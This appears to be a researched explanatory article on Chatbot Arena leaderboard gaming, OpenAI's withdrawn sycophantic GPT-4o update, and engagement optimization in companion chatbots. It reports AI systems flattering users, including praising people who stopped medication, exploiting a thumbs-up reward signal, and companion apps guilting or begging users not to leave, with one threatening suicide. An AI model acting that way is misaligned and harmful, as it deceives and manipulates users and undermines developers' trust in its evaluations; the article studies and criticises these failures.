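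Singh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model. The training runs differed only in the share of examples that came from Chatbot Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. They then gave each model the 500 questions of ArenaHard, a test that the Chatbot Arena team built from visitors' prompts. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

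| Share of Arena examples in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On the Arena scale, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent corresponds to about 200 points, ten times the inflation from 27 identical copies. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, did not improve, but they also didn't fall steadily as the share of Arena data rose, so there is little sign in them that the training did harm. The models had only become better at answering the kind of question that visitors ask, or at giving the kind of answer that GPT-4o tends to pick.

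LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an automated judge and no human votes. This is a strong objection because the 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena rankings comes from comparing different companies' models, and it may not hold for a model trained on data from the same source. The 200 points are therefore a poor prediction of results on the live site. Cohere's base model also had more room to improve than a leading company's nearly finished one. But the experiment may understate what a developer could do, because Singh and colleagues only trained the model to imitate example replies. They did not use the votes as a reward signal or try to find the best settings.

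The result also doesn't show which traits the model picked up. ArenaHard is mostly difficult problem-solving questions, and its judge's preferences don't separate correctness from style. Maverick is better evidence that tuning for voters changes a model's manner, though it is a single case and Meta kept the method private.

Developers collect the data for such training by entering models on the leaderboard. A company that serves its model from its own computers receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. When Cohere went from one private version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts are useful because some are sent again, as 7.3% of those from December 2024 were, word for word, in January. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data.

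LMArena also disputed the paper's figures on this point, saying that open models took part in 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. Most of the disagreement is over which models count as open. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for models whose developers publish everything and another 29.7% for models that people can download but not fully reproduce. Together they make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

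### What did Chatbot Arena change?

LMArena rejected the charge of favoritism. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many versions as the site had room for. By its count it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also agreed to some changes. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would label the released model's score provisional until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

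How well this works depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. If it does, the 20 points of luck in the earlier example shrink to about 7.5 after 2,000 new votes, because 1,200 of the 3,200 votes still come from the lucky test. If it discards them, the inflation disappears at once. Either way, a company can announce its rank on the day of release, when the score still contains the most luck.

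Arena's rules in 2026 are stricter about cases like Maverick's. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer who wants a public score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and to make that model generally available within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public one.

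Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the scores of all private versions and to cap the number a company may test at once, for example at three, but Arena did neither. Developers may still enter several anonymous versions, receive the results in private and withdraw any version they don't like.

In 2025, people who downloaded Maverick did not get the version that Meta had tuned for votes. Under the rule on identical versions, a developer who wants the same rank today has to give the tuned model to its users. This makes the ranking a better guide to what buyers will get, but as a side effect, whatever the developer does to please voters ends up in its product. A developer may hold back because customers will notice if the model has become tiresome.

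Arena now also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Readers can use the list to see which scores are old, but it doesn't correct them. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older prompts, even as the mix of prompts changes. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed was enough to change how the others ranked.

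### How much does the ranking matter in 2026?

Arena has grown quickly since the dispute. In May 2025 it raised $100 million at a reported valuation of $600 million. In January, LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation and claimed more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. In October, HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put the valuation at $3.1 billion.

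LMArena makes money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. The service started in September 2025, and by December its revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 million. The Next Web (2026) reports that the rate had risen to $100 million by June 2026. It adds that this income is less secure than subscription revenue because customers pay for what they use. In its January announcement, LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences".

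That spending is good evidence that developers care about the votes, and it is harder to dismiss than Arena's own account of its influence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also mentioned the leaderboard in a December 2025 memo. The evidence on buyers is weaker. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* credits the ranking with influencing funding, product launches and publicity, but none of this shows how many customers choose a model by its rank. The revenue figures don't separate laboratories from ordinary businesses either. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, infers from the rapid growth that the early revenue came from a few large customers.

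Arena therefore depends on some of the companies it ranks. It appears to depend on them mainly for fees, since the published lists of investors do not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. There is no evidence that paying customers get better scores. The voting is blind, and outsiders can check the ranking code and part of the data. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect the rules. Arena earns more when developers run more tests, so it has little financial reason to limit private testing, which is the reform its critics most wanted.

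Arena introduced an alignment ranking alongside its October funding, so it now measures more than preference. According to *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the ranking covers whether a model takes actions the user did not request, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Developers who compete on it would have a reason to reduce those faults. The report does not list flattery among the behaviors covered.

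## What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025?

The version of Maverick that Meta tuned for voters appeared only on the leaderboard. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on user ratings, to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI said it had released the update because test users liked it, although some of its expert testers had doubts. Employees later told reporters that the update also brought people back to ChatGPT more often. The update was sycophantic, and the older version that OpenAI restored probably was too.

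### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI started rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It expected users to find the change fairly subtle, so it did little to announce it. Altman wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". In the release note, reprinted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better choices about which memories to save, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI published no new benchmark results because it found the improvements hard to quantify, and that outside developers could not yet use the new version in their own software.

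Over the weekend, users posted many screenshots of ChatGPT's replies on social media. Willison's (2025) favorite was a reply to a Reddit user whose business idea was, literally, "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, according to the title of the Reddit post, advised the user to put $30,000 into it. In *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, Tangermann reported that another user begged ChatGPT to stop after it told them "you just said something deep as hell without flinching". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes more worrying replies, in which ChatGPT gave reassuring compliments to people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication.

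These examples show that the model could behave this way, but not how often it did. People post the most ridiculous replies they get, and some users wrote absurd prompts to provoke such replies. Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for flattery for months before the update, and that the update had made it worse.

OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early usage and feedback. According to The Decoder, Altman had admitted around the launch that the model "glazes too much", slang for gushing praise. On Sunday, April 27, he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier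 version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back before paying users, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

### What does OpenAI say went wrong in training?

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the week of the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer post on May 2 explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not said what the primary signal measures or how much weight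 each signal had.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An example with invented numbers shows how changes that pass individually can still fail together. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its replies before reinforcement learning. Training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^m, where *m* is the reward for a flattering reply minus the reward for a plain one. With the old reward signals, *m* is −2, so training suppresses flattery. The developer then tries three changes that each raise *m* by 1.

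| Changes included | Reward margin *m* for flattery | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 3% |
| Any one | −1 | 8% |
| Any two | 0 | 20% |
| All three | +1 | 40% |

A developer who tests each change separately sees flattery rise from 3% to 8%, which is easy to miss without a test for it. Adding up three such increases would predict about 19% for the full update, less than half the true figure. The danger is greatest when the primary signal has been restraining a strong tendency to flatter, which shows up only once that restraint is gone.

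It is uncertain whether this happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The direct test would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs signal, then without the memory changes, and compare the results. OpenAI has published no such comparison. The best outside evidence is Meta's experiment with hearts. Han and colleagues varied the weight of a single user signal and got a bubblier model with lower helpfulness scores. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed in GPT-4o's case.

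Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single replies, whereas reward models usually learn from pairs of replies. He also infers that this reward was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. With several rewards, he writes, reinforcement learning "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". "Always" is too strong, since a developer can give the simplest reward so little weight that it hardly matters. But praise may well earn a thumbs-up more easily than a better answer does, in which case even a modest weight could do harm.

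During the weekend many people suspected the system prompt instead. The hacker Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompt from before and after Sunday's fix, and Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI encouraged this theory by writing that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI later said that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The company also replaced the whole model a day after changing the prompt, which would have been unnecessary if the prompt had been the main problem.

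New instructions don't reliably fix sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) that telling a model not to be sycophantic may teach it to avoid only obvious sycophancy.

### Why did OpenAI release it?

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality. It also runs safety tests, which mostly cover direct harm that a malicious user could do. Experts on its staff talk with the model in what the company calls a "vibe check", and a small number of users try it in an A/B test. The April update's results in the automated tests and the A/B test generally looked good, but some of the experts said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

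None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, tells models to avoid it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's negative impressions, and it released the update, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

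Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation published in November 2025. Some employees spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers created many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

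User preference could therefore have favored flattery at two stages. Thumbs ratings influenced how the model wrote, and users' choices and return visits influenced which candidate OpenAI released. The first stage could have made every candidate somewhat sycophantic, and the second could have selected one of the most sycophantic. The reporting doesn't reveal how much the candidates differed in flattery, so outsiders can't tell which stage mattered more.

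The evidence that OpenAI tracked return visits is strong, because named officials confirmed it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. He said this was controversial at the time. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. The evidence that HH won on daily return is weaker, because it comes from the four unnamed employees and nobody has published the size of the difference or the length of the test. OpenAI's post mentions only "usage patterns".

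OpenAI and its employees also describe the internal warning differently. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about the change in tone and style. The testers belonged to the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone. One member told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. They also cite three employees who said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the channel existed before the launch, as the order of events in the article implies, OpenAI's statement makes the warning sound vaguer than it was. But the two accounts could also differ only in wording, since a formal complaint about "tone" might describe the same behavior.

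Lambert considers the episode an error of training and testing, though he reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field believe OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. People who shape model behavior at several laboratories told him they had more urgent problems than user retention, which he says "isn't remotely on their radar". He may be right about them, but Turley's product team did care about retention. If the people who compare A/B results care about retention, it can influence a release, so the process could select a flattering model without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

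OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, invite volunteers to try some models early, and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. If it keeps the last promise, doubts like those about HH could stop a release. OpenAI's first post also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but that might not have helped, because whether users come back daily is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and by the employees' account HH did well on it.

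### Why did test users like a model that the public mocked?

OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback suggests that people enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it. Goldman described something like this in *Fortune*. When she asked ChatGPT about an outline, it called her material "a game-changer" and praised her instincts. She admits this felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. A thumbs-up given right after the reply would not have reflected that later doubt. But if HH did increase daily return, its users did not tire of it enough to stay away during the test, so the explanation fits ratings better than return visits.

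The A/B test and the public complaints may also have reflected different groups of users. The test averaged over everyone who took part, while the complaints came from people who cared enough to post. Suppose 90% of users choose the new version over the old one 55% of the time, and the other 10% choose it only 30% of the time. The new version then wins 52.5% of all comparisons, which looks like a success. With 500 million weekly users, the group that dislikes it would still number 50 million, enough to fill social media with complaints.

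No published data show that the average user disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the users who hated it as OpenAI's "most vocal" ones. OpenAI said that by Sunday the model's behavior was clearly not meeting its expectations, but it did not say that ratings had fallen. The company may have withdrawn a model that most of its users still preferred.

The most alarming replies may have been too rare to affect any average. If the model praised a user for stopping medication in one conversation in 100,000, a test with a million conversations would contain about ten such cases. Some of those users might have clicked thumbs-up, because the model had told them what they wanted to hear. Adding more participants would not have solved this problem, and someone would have had to look for the behavior directly.

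Who judges the replies may also matter. In an A/B test, the person who receives the praise also rates it, while on social media strangers see it. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Anyone can see that this is silly, but someone with a real plan has reasons to believe the praise. Lambert quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who suspects, much like Shapira and colleagues, that letting people judge replies to their own prompts produces sycophancy. The screenshots may also have changed people's opinions, since praise means less once you know that the chatbot calls everyone a genius, which few people in a small A/B test would have known. Both ideas fit what happened, but there is no direct evidence for either from this case.

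Finally, users may have liked HH for reasons other than its flattery. OpenAI had also worked on its problem-solving and memory, and an A/B test compares whole versions, not single traits. Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. To find out whether users liked the flattery, OpenAI would have needed to test a third version with the same improvements but less flattery.

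The difference between averages and vocal minorities and these other improvements could explain the contradiction on their own, without assuming that most people enjoy being flattered. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about human nature than it first appears. It is much stronger evidence about testing, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days even though it had done well on the measures the company used to approve it.

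### Training on millions of comparisons

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that user preferences had played a large part in GPT-4o's training even before the thumbs signal, although OpenAI's posts can give the impression that the trouble began with that signal. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and it did so millions of times a day. People involved in training told the newspaper that GPT-4o learned from a distillation of these choices. OpenAI staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

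In a day or less, ChatGPT could show its users as many comparisons as the 2 million Chatbot Arena battles that Singh and colleagues studied. Many users presumably ignore them, but even a small share of answers would give OpenAI far more votes than outside researchers have. Unlike visitors to Chatbot Arena, ChatGPT users are also in the middle of their own work or private conversations, which offer more opportunities for flattery.

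*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that the shift to user feedback significantly raised the number of daily active users on internal dashboards. One person who had worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump". But prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

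Higher use without higher test scores is what one would expect if training on user choices mainly improved the model's manner, but it does not prove that the improvement was flattery. Users might also have preferred clearer explanations, answers of a more suitable length, or a model that better understood their requests, and a science test measures none of these. The evidence that use rose is also weak. The quotation comes from one unnamed person and gives no figure, and it is unclear whether the increase was measured in a randomized comparison. Daily totals also rise when a company adds features or gets publicity.

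According to the same report, success with users encouraged engineers to keep relying on these signals in later updates, although some employees had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This claim also comes from unnamed sources, but it is consistent with Altman's admission that more than one update had gone wrong.

The newspaper's account is compatible with OpenAI's. A thumbs-up rates one reply, while LUPO uses a user's choice between two, so thumbs ratings could have been a new reward signal even though the model had long learned from user choices. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on thumbs ratings in this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. If the new signal was the only cause, removing it would have been enough to fix the problem, but if user choices had already pushed GPT-4o toward flattery, earlier versions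 would also have flattered users, to a lesser degree.

### How sycophantic was the restored version?

OpenAI described the restored model as an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". Employees called it GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries date its release to late March. They count it among the "last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and programming.

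*The User Is Always… a Genius!* contradicts this, saying that OpenAI went back to a version from November 2024. The Times account seems more likely, because OpenAI said that it had returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and it had announced another update on March 27, after the November version (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*).

That update had just taken second place on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5, Willison noted. If it was GG, as the dates suggest, Arena's voters liked GG too. OpenAI had advertised better instruction-following, more creativity and fewer emojis, so neither the ranking nor the announcement gave buyers a reason to expect flattery. In March, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some of those conversations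 may have taken place before GG existed, so the problem may be older than GG.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of GPT-4o before, during and after the April update, so it is unclear how much the rollback helped. The withdrawn version was available for only a few days, and at launch it could not be reached through the API, which researchers normally use for automated tests. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It first offered to explore the idea metaphorically, then said there is no evidence that any human is a deity. That answer is sensible, but it is a single reply, and there is no reply from the withdrawn version to compare it with.

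In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler agreed that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy but questioned what such tests would have shown. A test can miss the behavior if its prompts don't resemble the conversations where users encounter it. For instance, a few blunt questions with false premises might not reveal a model that becomes more flattering over a long conversation about someone's plans.

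*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) later audited chatbots in the interface that ordinary users see. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than its successor, GPT-5, and pushed back less. GPT-5 itself averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn in these conversations, so GPT-4o clearly still had the trait after the rollback. The audit can't show whether HH was worse than the version of GPT-4o it tested, or by how much.

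The same audit also tested both models through the developer interface in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, an earlier test, from mid-August. GPT-4o behaved about the same both times, but the results for GPT-5 were completely reversed. An outside test of a chatbot can therefore be out of date within two months, even if the product's name has not changed.

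## What happens when a chatbot is trained to keep users coming back?

In 2023, Chai Research published retention figures for its app, which lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. The app showed users whichever of several replies a second model predicted would engage them most. This raised the share of users still active after 30 days by up to 30%, but Chai did not report how the replies changed. Later studies found that Meta's social chatbots became more upbeat while the company tuned them for engagement, and that several companion apps try to stop users from leaving, though nobody has shown that engagement training caused the apps' behavior. OpenAI has not published how much more often test users returned to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew.

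### How Chai's system works

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot built on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The company Chai fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland.

Chai used software to label replies yes or no based on what users did next, instead of paying people to rate them. One of these proxy labels counts a reply as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of more messages, usually one or two. Another counts it as engaging unless the user regenerated it. Chai also tried labels based on star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies.

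Chai then trained a reward model to predict the label. For a reply *r*, the reward model estimates

R(r) = P(label = 1 | r, conversation so far)

The chatbot writes four replies, and the app shows the one with the highest R. The chatbot itself stays the same. Choosing among 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but it takes four times as much computing.

Increasing the number of training examples from users tenfold added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5. A company with more users can therefore get better at lengthening conversations just by recording what those users do. An artificial delay of one second per reply shortened conversations by 3%, so conversation length also depends on things other than content.

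### Longer conversations and return visits

In its main test, Chai compared three reward models with a baseline that had none. It gave each version its own group of new users and followed them for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the baseline.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
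| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting continuation made conversations much longer but had the smallest effect on retention. Predicting regeneration had twice the effect on retention, though it barely lengthened conversations. That difference is larger than the margins of error, about 4.5 points either way, but the combined label's lead over the regeneration label is within them. So a chatbot can bring people back without lengthening each conversation, and a company that optimizes for length may be choosing the wrong replies even for its own purposes.

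Users regenerate replies they dislike, and the share of regenerated replies fell by about the same amount in all three groups. Better replies, by this measure, don't explain why people came back. The replies must have differed in some other way, which Irvine and colleagues did not look for. They don't report whether the favored replies were more flattering, more sexual, more dramatic or more likely to end in a question, and they didn't ask users whether they were glad of the extra time. Chai released its reward models, so an outsider could still find out which replies they score highly.

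The paper also doesn't give the baseline retention rate, so the absolute size of the effect is unclear. If 10% of users were still active on day 30, a 30% increase would bring that to 13%. The paper is unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results. According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the text is 54%.

The measure of conversation length also leaves out the heaviest use. Half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and one in a thousand had more than 5,000. The researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages because such extreme values make averages unstable. This is a reasonable statistical choice, but the reported averages would not have shown it if the reward model had made some users' long conversations much longer.

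### Which traits changed at Meta?

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version, measuring how regularly people used the characters and, among those who used them, how much. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in amount of use.

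Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that lectured the user fell from about 25% to under 18%. The model also refused fewer harmless requests. These changes fit the "bubbly" tone that Han and colleagues saw when another Meta team trained on hearts. But they don't show that cheerfulness kept people coming back, because Meta deliberately worked on several of these traits and part of the gain came from a new feature that let characters send pictures. The measures don't include flattery, agreement with false claims or attempts to stop a user from leaving.

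Nie and colleagues found that user signals made poor rewards. Like the hearts, thumbs-up often came at the end of a conversation, so a model that predicted them learned to favor pleasantries. The researchers compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. They decided not to use such signals directly in reinforcement learning, only to help pick example replies for fine-tuning.

Version 12 shows that actual engagement can fall even when predicted engagement rises. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, yet the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This rule guards against faulty predictions of engagement, but it doesn't protect users from a version that engages them at their own expense.

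A trait can also become more common during engagement training even if the score doesn't reward it. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the chat model copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, the chatbot's reply is a good test of whether it respects the user's wish to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) applied this test to six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to make the user stay, such as guilt, pleading, or a hint that the user was about to miss something.

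They found such attempts in 59% of answers from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. They found none in the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for well-being.

Chai is the one company here known to have trained for engagement, and it had the lowest rate of the five. That is a reason not to assume that optimization explains the behavior. Engagement training could still contribute, because the audit took place about two years after Chai's paper and the other companies may train for engagement too. On some of these apps users write the characters, and a character described as a jealous boyfriend will object when the user says goodbye. Models may also learn clinging farewells from fiction. De Freitas and colleagues list optimization, developers' instructions and fine-tuning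 as possible causes but don't determine which is responsible.

Their experiments tested how such answers affect people. In one, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six answers at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app that included one of these answers, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

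| Companion's answer | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs, claiming to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

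All five manipulative answers prolonged the chat. The promise of "one more thing" led to about 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye, but that was still fewer than four messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time. Part of the effect occurs because the user has to reply to hear what the one thing is.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five answers. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. Among a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. A company that counts messages would record all of these replies as engagement.

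Begging and grabbing made people much more likely to say they would quit, but the "one more thing" hook, which held people longest, did not. A company that used A/B tests to track both chat length and cancellations would therefore tend to drop the crude tactics and keep the hook. The evidence for this prediction is weak because it rests on what people said after reading a single exchange. Users who hear "one more thing" every night might well tire of it. The participants were also paid and had no attachment to the companion, so the effect on regular users could be larger or smaller.

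Regular users report similar behavior. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common this is. Companies also write some emotional appeals themselves. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), users who try to delete their Character.AI account see a pop-up warning that they will lose "the love we shared".

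### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies have optimized for engagement for much longer than chatbot companies, and researchers have compared the results with what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, without knowing which list it came from.

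Twitter's own A/B tests had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18, and those tweets expressed far more anger. Engagement and stated preference agreed weakly on average but disagreed on politics, a sensitive subject. A company looking only at the overall average would miss that disagreement.

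The gap also depends on which behavior the company counts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values people say they hold with the values expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter). People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies the correlation was close to zero, probably because people often reply to argue. This result is tentative, since it comes from only about 65 replies. In code that Twitter published in 2023, the feed algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

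Chai's continuation label likewise counts replies, and it helped retention least in Chai's test. In the farewell experiment, people replied out of anger or politeness while trying to leave. These findings come from very different settings, but they all suggest that a reply is weak evidence that someone wanted the message they received.

Asking people what they want has its own bias. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by stated preference, the selection became less angry and less partisan. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility toward that side stayed about the same. A chatbot trained on stated preferences might likewise become less manipulative but more agreeable.

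### Does retention measure usefulness?

Retention is arguably a better measure of usefulness than clicks or conversation length. By the next day or month, a user has had some chance to find out whether the advice worked, and most people won't keep using a tool that wastes their time when they can easily switch to a rival. Chai's results fit this view, since avoiding replies that users rejected raised retention more than prolonging conversations did. Enjoyment may also be the whole purpose of a companion app, and a person who returns every evening to a story they like is not obviously being exploited.

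But people also return out of habit or loneliness, and some good help means they don't need to come back. A chatbot that teaches someone to write their own job applications may lose that user to one that writes each application for them, and so score lower on retention.

Research hasn't yet established how common compulsive chatbot use is. The study that UBC News describes analyzed 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some had tried to quit and relapsed, and one reported chest pain when not chatting. The posts show that some people lose control of their use, but all of them came from people who already saw a problem. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies, which found that the evidence doesn't show a distinct behavioral addiction.

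Correlations between heavy use and well-being can't establish cause either. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users linked intense use to lower well-being among people with few offline contacts. The chatbots may have made these people unhappy, or they may have used chatbots more because they were already unhappy.

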